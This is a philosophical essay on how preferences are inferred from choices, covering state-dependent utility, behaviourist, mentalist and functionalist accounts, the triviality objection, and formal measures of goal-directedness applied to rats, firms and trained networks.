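Suppose tomorrow will be either rainy or sunny, and Ann and Ben are each indifferent between getting £1 if it rains and £1 if it is sunny. Ann thinks rain has a probability of 1/2 and values £1 equally in any weather, so each bet is worth 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to her. Ben thinks rain has a probability of only 1/3, but £1 is worth twice as much to him when it rains because he needs it for the bus. The bets are therefore also equal for him, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

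Offering them more bets won't reveal the difference. Suppose each of them values money in proportion to the amount. A bet that pays £r in rain and £s in sun is worth (r + s)/2 to Ann and 2(r + s)/3 to Ben. Ben's figure is always four thirds of Ann's, so they rank every bet in the same order. A new forecast that doubles the odds of rain for both of them doesn't help either. Ann will put the probability of rain at 2/3 and Ben at 1/2, and each will value the bet on rain twice as much as the bet on sun.

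Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane analysed this problem, known as state-dependent utility, in 1990. In every state, one can multiply the utilities by some positive number, divide the probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, all without changing the ranking of bets. So choices among bets fix only the product of probability and utility in each state, up to a common scale.

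Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only because it uses a utility function that assigns each outcome the same value in every state. His axioms don't guarantee that the chooser's own values are like this. They require more money to be better than less in both rain and sun, which is true for Ben, but they don't require an extra pound to be worth the same amount in both. Ben can therefore satisfy the axioms, and someone using Savage's method will wrongly conclude that he thinks rain is 50% likely. Treating "£1 in the rain" and "£1 in the sun" as different outcomes would avoid this, but it brings back the impossible acts, because nobody can receive £1 in the rain on a sunny day.

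This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to learn what Ann and Ben value, because rain makes money more valuable to Ben but doesn't change its value to Ann. A bookmaker who only wants to predict which bets they will take can ignore it.

### Acting as if

A more general objection is that a representation theorem shows only that a person chooses as if she had certain probabilities and utilities. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that the same preferences can be described differently. In his description, each probability p is replaced by a number b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. For each state, the person multiplies the outcome's utility by b and subtracts the utility from the product, then she adds up the results. The total is always nine times the expected utility, so she makes the same choices without having probabilities or maximising expected utility. Christopher Meacham and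 Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that such theorems can't by themselves show what an agent believes and desires, even if the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.

The Stanford notes accept that another formula might match a person's psychology better than Savage's does, but maintain that the best explanation of preferences that satisfy his axioms is still that the probabilities and utilities correspond to her beliefs and desires. This is fairly convincing against Zynda's example, since his 1-to-10 scale may just be another way of writing down the same beliefs, as Fahrenheit and Celsius are two ways of writing down the same temperature. It is less convincing in Ben's case, because someone who thinks sun is twice as likely as rain has different beliefs from someone who thinks they are equally likely. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* likewise argues that representations which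 determine the same preferences are not always psychologically equivalent.

David Lewis suggested a way to choose among them in his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation". He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis regarded decision theory as part of the answer, calling it "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons" (quoted in Thoma 2021, *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*). He thought the interpreter should also be charitable, as well as fitting Karl's behaviour. This means attributing to Karl the beliefs that reasonable methods of inference would produce from his evidence, and basic values that make sense given our own and his life history. If Ben has lived in a place where it rains on one day in three, a charitable interpreter would favour the correct interpretation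 of his bets.

Lewis believed that if two conflicting interpretations satisfied all the known constraints, some constraints must still be missing. He did not prove this, and his method depends on how much the interpreter and the subject have in common. An experimenter who knows what a rat has experienced can reasonably guess what it expects. Its values are harder to guess by analogy with ours, although its need for food and water is a starting point. For a household or a trained model, it is less clear what values a charitable interpreter should assume. A subject may also be bad at turning its beliefs and wants into choices, which adds another unknown.

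### Options as the chooser sees them

Behaviourists about preference have a simpler reply to the argument from belief. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that it shows only that they must accept a "limited mentalism" about the options. The observer should describe the options to fit the chooser's beliefs, and can still treat preference as choice between them. On this approach, Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado. The two diners made different choices, because Tony thought only one of the two restaurants was open, while Vincent thought he could go to either. Only Vincent's choice reveals how he ranks the restaurants.

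Guala considers this scientifically sensible but thinks it defeats the purpose of behaviourism, which was to do without psychological concepts such as belief. For Thoma, the purpose is to have a theory that applies to any creature that responds consistently to what it believes or registers about its options, whatever causes its choices.

Beck objects that the observer needs to know more than the chooser's beliefs. Sam has countless beliefs about her lunch, and the observer has to decide which belong in the description. Under Thoma's rule, the observer includes any feature that would change the choice if the chooser believed it was present rather than absent. For the person who drinks tea before meetings, the description has to mention the meeting but can leave out the colour of the mug. Beck argues that this rule works because it selects the features that matter to the chooser's preferences.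 If so, Thoma relies on information about what motivates the chooser without describing it that way.

Beck is probably right that the two lists of features would be the same. But an observer could compile the list without investigating motives, by changing first the mug and then the day's appointments, and recording when the drink changes. Whether this successfully defends behaviourism depends on whether a preference explains why someone responds to meetings or is just that pattern of response. Both sides agree that the observer has to know what the chooser takes the options to be. The structural claim should therefore be about how a system chooses among options given how it registers them, which a record of its movements alone may not show.

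### Subjects that cannot be asked

An observer can ask Tony whether he thought Vesuvio was closed, but a rat can't answer such a question, so the experimenter has to control what it has learned. Suppose a rat keeps pressing the lever for plain water. It may prefer plain water, or it may not have tried the other lever since that lever began delivering sugar water. To rule out the second explanation, the experimenter can run sessions in which only one lever works at a time, so that the rat tastes both drinks, and then let it choose freely. The experimenter can then swap the drinks, repeat the single-lever sessions and test the rat again. If the rat switches levers to get plain water, it is probably choosing by the drink. If it keeps pressing the same lever, it may be choosing by position or out of habit.

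Animals need much longer training to learn the odds of a gamble. If a lever delivers sugar water 80% of the time, about one in eight runs of ten presses will deliver it six times or fewer, and a rat with that experience might reasonably expect worse odds than the experimenter intended. After 200 presses, the proportion will usually be within six percentage points of 80%. Even then, the experimenter has to assume that the rat's expectations match the frequencies it has seen.

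Under the same assumption, training can separate probability from utility. Suppose the box becomes hot or cool after each choice. One lever delivers water if the box becomes hot, and the other delivers the same amount if it becomes cool. If the rat has learned that the box becomes hot after one choice in three, and it is indifferent between the levers, water must be worth twice as much to it in the heat. This method applies Lewis's principle of charity, with the experimenter supplying the evidence, and it works only if the rat learns as the experimenter assumes. The training may also change what the rat wants. For example, a rat that has drunk sugar water hundreds of times may be tired of it.

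An experimenter can choose how to describe two tasks to a trained model but often hasn't controlled the data that shaped how the model responds to such descriptions. If the model chooses "write a story" over "summarise a report", it may be responding to the kind of work or to an association between reports and long documents. Stating the length of both tasks, and then varying it, would help distinguish these explanations.

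## Is a preference the pattern of choice or a state behind it?

Even when an observer knows what a chooser takes its options to be, and the choices fit one ranking, people disagree about what the observer has found. Behaviourists say the preference is the pattern of choice, while mentalists say it is a state of mind that produces the pattern. Guala defends a third view, that a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways, and that a mind, a voting rule or a machine could equally well produce this disposition. Worms, firms and trained networks can all choose in an orderly way, so whether they have preferences depends partly on which view is right.

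### The case for leaving the mechanism out

The behaviourism that economists defend applies only to "prefers" as a technical term in economics, where it refers to patterns of choice. As Beck explains, a behaviourist economist can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean that she values the red more.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave an especially radical defence of this position in their 2008 essay "The Case for Mindless Economics". Dietrich and List find three claims in it: that only evidence about choices should count for or against an economic theory, that a theory's content consists entirely of what it implies about choices, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function. Suppose one economist thinks a shopper buys the same bread out of habit, and another thinks she compares every loaf on the shelf.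 Given the second claim, Gul and Pesendorfer would say that the two economists hold the same economic theory if they predict the same purchases at all prices.

Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. The evidence available to a science also grows, as it did in physics when experimenters detected the Higgs boson, which until then had only been predicted.

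Thoma defends a more moderate behaviourism. She doesn't deny that choices have mental causes, but argues that these vary so much that a theory of choice does better to leave them unspecified. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long calculation, and psychologists disagree about how most of these processes work. A model that describes only what someone would choose doesn't depend on which psychologists are right. It also applies to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. This is useful to anyone studying a worm or a trained network, because they can measure its preferences without first deciding whether it has a mind.

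### Can a pattern explain a choice?

The main objection to behaviourism, apart from the argument from belief, is that it makes preferences useless for explaining choices. Philosophers call this the argument from causality. If preferring falafel to kebab is just choosing falafel over kebab, then "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Nothing can cause itself, yet economists often cite preferences as causes of choices.

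Some behaviourists accept the conclusion. The economist Ken Binmore says that we describe Pandora as preferring b to a because she chooses b, and that it is a fallacy to think she chooses b because it has more utility for her. On his view, we can use preferences to predict choices, but they don't explain them.

Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that behavioural preferences can causally explain choices. She takes a behavioural preference to be a disposition to choose the same option whenever the agent is in a certain type of context. She also assumes that one thing causally explains another if changing the first would have changed the second. An agent's choices depend in this way on the rule it follows.

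Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal has a threshold, which is the minimum share of its neighbours that must belong to its own group. If the share is too low, the animal moves to the nearest empty cell where it is high enough. With a threshold of 40% and eight neighbours, a dog stays if four of them are dogs and moves if only three are. When the groups are about the same size and have the same threshold, the grid ends up random if the threshold is below one third and segregated if it is above. The model doesn't specify why the dogs have this threshold. They might be afraid of cats or fond of other dogs, and the result would be the same.

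This example convincingly shows behavioural preferences explaining something, because the thresholds are clearly distinct from the segregation they produce. Vredenburgh grants that the model is highly simplified and leaves out house prices, budgets and institutions. Explaining one dog's move by its own threshold is less informative, but it still implies that the dog moved because too few of its neighbours were dogs, and that it would have stayed if enough of them had been. Both claims would be false if the dog had moved because its landlord evicted it.

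Vredenburgh goes further and argues that behavioural preferences sometimes explain choices better than psychological ones do. This can happen when different mechanisms produce the same disposition, when the disposition depends on the environment as much as on the agent, or when the environment leaves the agent little freedom. For example, if someone can afford only rice and lentils, how much she likes lobster does little to explain what she buys.

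Beck asks what an experimenter would have to change to test such explanations. Suppose Maria chooses coffee over tea, and also prefers a coin toss that might win her coffee to one that might win her tea. Economists usually assume that a person who makes one of these choices will also make the other. A mentalist can explain both by one underlying state, since changing that state would change both choices. A behaviourist who says that the first choice causes the second has to consider changing the first choice alone, perhaps by pushing Maria's hand towards the tea. But this would not change her motives, so she would still prefer the coin toss for coffee.

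This is a good objection to the idea that one act of choosing causes another. It is less effective against Vredenburgh, because changing a disposition means changing something about the agent or its surroundings, which could affect both choices. Beck partly anticipates this reply and asks how a behaviourist who allows such changes would differ from a functionalist, who defines a mental state by the role it plays.

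### The case for a state of mind

In everyday speech, people who say they prefer coffee to tea are expressing an attitude that helps explain what they order. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines this attitude more precisely as a total comparative evaluation. Someone prefers a to b if she judges a to be better after weighing every relevant consideration. Someone who likes wine more than water may still prefer water tonight because she is driving. For Hausman, these evaluations combine with beliefs to cause choices.

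This account explains why Tony's choice of restaurant shouldn't be treated as his preference, since his evaluation stays the same when he learns that Vesuvio is closed. But a complete ranking would require a person to evaluate every pair of options she might ever face, which Hausman himself calls a "remarkable intellectual achievement". Beck adds that if a preference already includes every relevant consideration, it is almost true by definition that people with accurate beliefs choose what they prefer. Explaining a single choice by a total evaluation may therefore be nearly as uninformative as explaining it by a behavioural preference.

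Dietrich and List make a more general case for mentalism by comparing preferences with electrons. Nobody can see an electron, but charged particles leave trails of water droplets in a cloud chamber, and the best theory of such trails includes electrons. Scientists normally accept that the entities in their best theories are real, unless they have independent reason to doubt those theories. The best economic theories of decision-making include something that motivates action, which is the role of preferences, and something that represents the world, which is the role of beliefs. Dietrich and List conclude that economists should accept both as real. They count both as mental states because playing either role is at least a sign of being a mental state.

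They don't think this turns economics into brain science. In their view, the mind belongs to a higher level of description than the brain, and a theory of preferences can be true without mentioning neurons.

The comparison with physics is weaker than it first appears, because physicists can measure an electron's charge in one kind of experiment and use the result to predict what happens in a very different kind. An economist who infers preferences from choices and uses them only to predict more choices hasn't passed a similar test. The argument also assumes that the theories are good, and many people violate the axioms of the standard theory. Dietrich and List would reply that all theories simplify, including theories of planets and volcanoes, but a simplified theory gives less reason to believe in every part of it.

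Mentalism is more persuasive when other kinds of evidence are available. Dietrich and List discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple and takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, she takes the small one. No single ranking of the three apples fits both choices. She may be following a rule of politeness that she resents, she may want her host's approval, or she may care about leaving the largest apple for somebody else. All three explanations fit what she did, but they give her different motives. Her stated reasons and her behaviour in new situations could help to distinguish them. Someone who accepts only the original choices as evidence cannot tell which is correct, and Gul and Pesendorfer's second claim implies that if the explanations agreed about all her choices, there would be nothing to find out.

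### Coffee, tea and detailed options

Thoma argues that the preferences in economic models are usually too detailed to be the attitudes people cite in everyday explanations. In her example, a coffee drinker switches to tea before a meeting, and a flatmate can easily explain this by the drinker's taste for coffee and wish to stay calm. Each of these attitudes concerns one feature of the situation and helps to explain many other choices. The options in an economist's ranking are far more detailed, such as "coffee on a morning when I have no meeting, am not running late and am not using up the last of the milk".

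Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to options like these. On a quiet morning the drinker is half asleep and thinks only about how good coffee would taste. If she had a meeting, she would remember it and reconsider, so her choices are consistent. But she never compares the full descriptions of the options. If having a preference requires consciously evaluating them, as Thoma takes Hausman's account to imply, the drinker has no preference in this case, although she chooses intentionally and for a reason.

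A mentalist could say that she weighs the options unconsciously. Thoma accepts that something like this may happen, but sees no reason to think the weighing produces a detailed attitude, which then produces a choice. The weighing could lead directly to the choice, and a theory that leaves out the attitude is simpler and explains just as much.

She also argues that detailed preferences explain little even when people have them. Suppose a child swaps one mythical-creature card for another and says she did it because she preferred the new card. An adult would still want to know whether she liked the picture, needed the card to complete a set or expected it to help her in a game. A longer description of the card wouldn't show which features she wanted and which she merely put up with. An observer could find out by looking for a pattern in many swaps, whether or not the observer regards the child's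 ranking of cards as a state of mind.

If Thoma is right, Dietrich and List have a problem too, because they compare the role of preferences in economics to the role of desires in everyday explanation. Beck replies that functionalists can take the role from economic theory instead of everyday psychology. The drinker's preference is then whatever mechanism makes her choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings. She needn't be conscious of all of it, and the part that responds to meetings can be inactive on days when she has none.

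This reply also weakens Thoma's argument for behaviourism. Functionalists care only about the role a mechanism plays, so they can leave the mechanism unspecified and apply the same theory to different species. They can also remain neutral between psychological theories and keep economics separate from neuroscience, so these advantages don't favour behaviourism or functionalism.

Beck thinks functionalism has a further advantage. Suppose an economist observes the drinker only on quiet days, and gives her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function fits all the observed choices, but it is wrong about the mechanism, which would make her choose tea before a meeting. A correct function would rule out any mechanism that couldn't produce the whole range of her choices, so we would learn something about their causes. But Thoma counts what people would choose as well as what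 they do choose, so she can also say that the first function is wrong. The example refutes only a behaviourist who identifies preferences with the choices someone has actually made.

### How different are functionalism and behaviourism?

Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, argues that there is no sharp line between a pattern of choice and a state behind it. In his example, Eve has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the top card in a deck is a diamond. One gamble plays Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith if it isn't, so its expected utility is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. A second gamble swaps the songs and has an expected utility of 85. Eve therefore ranks Aerosmith for certain highest, then the first gamble, then the second, and Beyoncé for certain lowest.

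A behaviourist says only that Eve would pick whichever available option is highest in this order. A functionalist adds that Eve has physical variables that play the roles of her utilities and her probability. If their values changed, her choices would change to match. In Clarke's version, these variables also have typical causes and effects outside her choices. Spending time with Aerosmith fans raises her utility for the band, and a high utility makes her smile when she hears the song. The hypothesis does not specify where in Eve the variables are or what they are made of.

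Two machines could choose exactly as Eve does but work differently inside. The first stores the numbers 100, 80 and 0.25 and uses them to calculate expected utilities. The second stores a list of answers, one for each of the eleven menus that contain at least two of the four options. If an engineer changes 100 to 60 in the first machine, the order of all four options reverses, so the machine chooses differently from every menu. Changing one entry in the second machine's list changes only one choice. The first machine seems to contain something that plays the role of a utility, while the second seems to contain only a record of what to choose.

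But someone could treat the second machine's whole list as a single variable, with the value "100" for the present list and "60" for a list in the reverse order. Replacing the list would then count as changing the utility, and the second machine would pass the test too. Clarke argues more generally that functionalism collapses into a theory of dispositions linking inputs to outputs unless functionalists restrict what counts as a genuine cognitive variable. If they do restrict it, they commit economists to risky claims about what happens in the brain.

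An economist who wants to predict demand for bread has good reason to avoid this risk, but it may be worth taking for someone asking whether a network has preferences. Otherwise, functionalism adds nothing testable to a claim about choices.

### Preference as a disposition

Guala agrees with behaviourists that a theory of choice can leave out the mechanism, and with mentalists that preferences are real causes. He treats preferences as dispositions, meaning that a system's causal properties make it act in a certain way when certain circumstances arise. For preferences, those circumstances include the system's beliefs, which is why he rejects behaviourism.

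Knowing something's dispositions can help predict what it will do without explaining how it works. Molière made fun of doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This doesn't explain how opium works, but knowing that it has this property is useful if you need to sleep. Similarly, knowing that Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio doesn't explain what happens in his head when he reads the menu, but it can help predict whether he would go elsewhere if that pizza cost five dollars more.

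Guala uses this point to separate the work of economists, who use preferences to explain choices, from that of psychologists, who explain why human preferences have the form they do. His main example is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present situation, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people simplify their options before evaluating them, which would help explain this pattern. Guala argues that they described human preferences better and explained them psychologically, but did not show that every preference must be psychological.

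Guala's comparison of preference with force in physics allows the same pattern of choice to have different explanations. Suppose a buyer compares three cars two at a time, and picks whichever is better on at least two of comfort, speed and price. Car X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, so the buyer's preferences form a cycle. A hiring committee's majority votes can form the same cycle. Presenting the cars differently might help the buyer, but the committee needs a different voting procedure. In Guala's view, the explanation comes from sociology for committees, engineering for robots and psychology for humans.

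The comparison with force shows that an abstract concept can be scientifically respectable, but it doesn't show that preferences in people, committees and robots have as much in common as forces do. A physicist can measure the gravitational and magnetic forces on an object in newtons and add them, whereas the preferences of a rat and a committee have no common unit.

Guala's view also has to exclude some behaviour from counting as preference. He suggests that an addict's drug use would fall outside the theory of choice if it didn't respond to any change in costs, although he notes that even addicts usually respond to some extent. On this test, a system has preferences only if its choices shift systematically when costs and benefits change.

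### Worms, firms and networks

The accounts have different implications for systems that cannot introspect or may not have minds.

| Account | Worm | Firm | Trained network | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Yes, if its choices are consistent | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Choices, including in new conditions |
| Total comparative evaluation | Probably not | Only if the firm itself makes judgements | Only if it judges options overall | Signs of judgement, such as weighing reasons |
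| Functionalism | Yes, if an internal state plays the right role | Yes, if its procedures do | Yes, if internal variables do | Choices, and the effects of changing the suspected state |
| Dispositional view | Yes, with a biological basis | Yes, with an institutional basis | Yes, with a computational basis | Systematic responses to costs and benefits |

A behaviourist has some reason to attribute preferences to the worm that satisfied GARP. A functionalist would also want to know whether some state in the worm's nervous system guides its choices between different foods, and whether changing that state changes those choices together. Similar questions arise about value signals in animal brains. In a firm, an investigator could look at how the board sets targets and whether a new target changes decisions in several departments.

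A trained network is easier to examine in one respect, because its developers can change its internal numbers directly. Suppose a network usually chooses to write stories rather than summarise reports, and changing one internal variable makes it less likely to choose stories across many differently worded offers, without affecting its ability to write them. A functionalist would then have evidence that the variable plays the role of a preference. If the change affected only offers containing the word "story", the variable would look more like one entry in the second machine's list. Neither result would show that the network consciously evaluates anything.

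### Which disagreements are about words

Guala disagrees with Dietrich and List about whether preferences are mental, but they agree about most of the facts. All three think preferences are real, help to explain choices and can have different physical bases. Dietrich and List call a preference mental because of the role it plays. Guala says most economists use "mental" for what the psychology of human decisions studies, and he doesn't want to apply it to a committee or a robot. They could agree about how a robot works and still disagree about whether to call its preferences mental.

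Guala also thinks that calling all these preferences mental would be scientifically useful if one science could explain them in people, groups, crabs and robots, but he doubts that any science will. He points out that functionalism began partly as a way to study minds without studying the brain. Behavioural economists want to study the processes behind economic choices, so "mentalism" can stand for opposite ideas about what researchers should do.

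Whether internal evidence can overturn a claim based on choices is partly a substantive question. Often the record of choices is incomplete. Neither Tony nor Vincent gives money for the Christmas fair, but Beck points out that Tony's regret is evidence that he would give if he expected others to. Gul and Pesendorfer would exclude this evidence. A more moderate behaviourist can accept it as a clue to what Tony would choose, and Clarke notes that psychological evidence can test claims that are only about choices in this way. Beck objects that behaviourists can't easily explain why regret is a clue. A behaviourist could answer that people who express this kind of regret have often given when others did, though a mentalist can also explain why this happens.

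The disagreement is harder to resolve if two systems would make the same choices in every situation. A behaviourist would say that they have the same preferences, whatever is inside them. Guala would probably agree and leave their internal differences to engineers. A functionalist who restricts what counts as a genuine variable could say that only one of them has preferences. On that view, the structural claim would need to cover how the system is organised as well as the order of its choices, but not what the system is made of.

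Real systems are unlikely to match so perfectly. If both of Eve's machines are told that the chance of a diamond is 75%, the first machine can update one number and will then rank the second gamble above the first gamble. The second machine will go on choosing as before unless its list also has entries for the new odds. An experimenter could therefore tell the machines apart without opening them, by varying the information they receive as well as the menus. A machine with a much longer list could also pass this test, but the list would need separate entries for every probability the experimenter might try.

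## If any behaviour can be described as maximising something, does everything have preferences?

All these accounts start from choices that fit a ranking, so they would be of little use if any behaviour fitted one. A short proof suggests that any behaviour does. If we give a utility of 1 to what the system did on each occasion and 0 to everything else it might have done, then the system took the option with the highest utility every time. Even a stone dropped off a bridge maximises utility as it falls, because the path it takes is worth 1 and every other path 0.

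This is the triviality objection to the structural claim. If a system has preferences whenever some utility function describes its behaviour, then stones and rivers have preferences, and we learn nothing about a rat when we are told that it has preferences.

Choices can break GARP, as the rat's did when it took (2, 4) on Monday and (4, 2) on Tuesday. This doesn't contradict the proof, because GARP and the proof define options differently. GARP treats (2, 4) as the same bundle on both days, so Monday's choice limits what the rat can consistently choose on Tuesday. The proof treats "(2, 4) on Monday" and "(2, 4) on Tuesday" as different options with unrelated utilities, so no option ever comes up twice and no choice can contradict another.

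*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) makes a related point about the claim that actions reveal preferences. If a man joins a riot against the government, it is trivially true that he preferred rioting to not rioting. But he may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay out, and not because he wants a change of government. Likewise, the utility function in the proof shows only that a system prefers what it does in this trivial sense.

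### How finely to describe the options

An investigator can reach the same trivial result more gradually, by redescribing the options whenever a choice looks inconsistent. Some redescriptions are sensible, as *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) shows with two examples. In one, a dinner guest politely takes nothing when only one apple is left in the basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her choice between an apple and nothing reverses when a second apple is added to the menu, which breaks the weak axiom even though her behaviour isn't odd.

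In the other example, a woman would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but she would stay at home if he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding an option she doesn't want reverses her choice between tea and staying at home. Biologists have also looked for this kind of reversal in animals.

The offer of cocaine changes her choice because it reveals something about her host. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the case by separating what she can choose from what may result. She likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine least. When he offers only tea, she doesn't know which kind of house it is. If the first three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0 to her, she should accept whenever she thinks the house is more than 60% likely to be drug-free. Once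 he mentions cocaine, that probability falls to zero and she stays at home, although her ranking of outcomes hasn't changed.

The guest, by contrast, learns nothing new about the first apple from seeing the second. Bossert and Suzumura deal with her case by adding a norm, which they represent as a list of the options she may not choose from each menu. She must then pick the best remaining option. If the norm forbids taking the only apple, she can leave it and still prefer apples to nothing.

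Without some limit on norms, however, any system's choices would count as consistent under this method. For each menu, an investigator could claim that a norm forbids every option the system didn't choose. Only its actual choices would remain, and these fit a ranking in which all options are equally good. Bossert and Suzumura show how to include a norm in a theory of choice, but they don't recommend arbitrary norms. The investigator needs some other reason to think the chooser is following the norm.

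In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome proposed a general rule that we may treat two outcomes as different only if the difference between them could justify preferring one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would choose Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose mountaineering over staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His choices run in a circle unless "staying at home" and "staying at home after turning down the mountains" are different outcomes. Broome's rule allows that distinction if avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference. It wouldn't allow us to treat buying plums on a Tuesday as a different outcome from buying them on another day for a shopper who buys plums rather than pears every day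 except Tuesday but has no reason to treat Tuesdays differently.

This rule blocks the trivial proof, because having taken an option doesn't give a system a reason to prefer it. But the rule relies on a judgement about what counts as a reason, which a record of choices doesn't contain. Sen argues more generally that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. If he is right, the structural claim can't rest on the form of a system's choices alone, and somebody also has to decide which differences between options matter.

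The dinner guest can explain that she was being polite, but a rat can't give its reasons. The rule Thoma uses for describing options doesn't require reasons, but it allows too many descriptions to be useful here. If a rat presses the left lever whatever it delivers, its choices among drinks look confused, yet they perfectly fit a ranking of "left" above "right". An experimenter who wants to apply Broome's rule can instead use biology to judge what gives a rat reason to treat two drinks differently. Thirst, effort and danger plausibly do, while the side of the box usually doesn't.

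Such a standard is harder to find for a trained model. Suppose the model always does whichever of two tasks comes first in the message. We would probably call this carelessness in a person, because the order gives no reason to prefer either task. But nobody knows what is good or bad for the model the way biologists know what is good or bad for a rat. The experimenter can at least settle on a description of the options before the trials begin, then check whether the resulting ranking predicts the model's later choices.

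### Making the description earn its place

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer to the triviality objection also relies on prediction. He distinguished several strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how it is built. From the intentional stance, we treat it "as if it were a rational agent", work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, something has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. The utility function in the trivial proof fails this test because nobody can write it down until the system has acted.

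In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing every item. The description can contain errors, as long as it is still shorter than the list once corrections are added. Suppose a rat takes sugar water over plain water on 950 trials out of 1,000. Listing every choice takes 1,000 binary digits. Identifying the 50 exceptions to the rule "always sugar water" takes only about 290, plus a few for the rule itself. The trivial utility function is no shorter than the list, since it has to include every choice.

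Computer scientists have turned this idea into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The observer assumes that the mouse wants cheese and is free to choose how competent to suppose it is. The best prediction gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8. The score for one decision is the average of

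ln(predicted probability of the decision) − ln(1 / number of options).

For the mouse this is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. Multiplying all the utilities by two doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect.

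A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the observer can predict it equally well by supposing that it is perfectly bad at getting cheese. The score therefore measures how closely the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, but not whether the mouse wants it. The same ambiguity arises in attempts to infer a goal from actions.

Reaching an easy goal provides less evidence of a preference for it. MacDermott and colleagues tested this by computing the best way to reach a target in a small simulated world with a cliff along one side. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more ways of moving would succeed. Similarly, passing a GARP test provides less evidence when most random choosers would pass it too.

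MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their measure can become trivial too. If the goal can be any function of a system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score. They therefore measure goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up, and warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

This precaution doesn't exclude the stone. We can treat its direction at each moment as a decision between up, down and sideways, and its height as the possible goal. The stone always goes down, so an observer who assumes that it wants to be lower predicts it perfectly, and the stone gets the maximum score of ln 3, about 1.1. We can't exclude it by saying that stones don't make decisions, because the measure was supposed to help us find out which things do. The measure fails here because it compares the goal only with random guessing,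 and gravity explains the stone's fall at least as well as the goal does.

### A goal against a mechanism

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the missing comparison. They define a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. An observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of description and updates them by Bayes's rule:

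P(agent | record) = G / (G + D).

G is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same average for the device descriptions. Both averages weight each description by how plausible it was before the behaviour was observed. A stone that wanted to reach the ground could take many different paths, so the agent description gives little probability to the particular curve it follows. Newton's laws predict that curve, so the device description fits the stone's behaviour better.

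Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it chooses each move according to its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations, with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. If the triangle is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes mistakes.

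When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds overwhelmingly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were over 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. They were nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. Even an inefficient route can be strong evidence of a goal if it is long and hard to explain in any other way. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the probability that it was a device was 92%, but neither description fitted it well.

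The result depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In one test, the triangle approached one balloon and then turned towards another. The observer clearly classified it as an agent if agents could change their goals, but as a device if they couldn't. Allowing unlimited changes could make any path look purposeful, so Orseau and colleagues give goal changes a low probability. At step 50, for example, an agent has only about a 2% chance of abandoning its present goal.

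The result also depends on the starting weights. A standard choice is to halve a description's weight for every extra binary digit it needs. But a long enough device description can include the whole procedure for pursuing a goal, so it never has to be longer than the agent description by more than a fixed amount. Penalising slow calculations as well can make devices so unlikely that everything looks like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They call their definition of agency relative because whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's knowledge and resources. The definition therefore can't establish that a system has preferences independently of the observer, as the structural claim seems to require.

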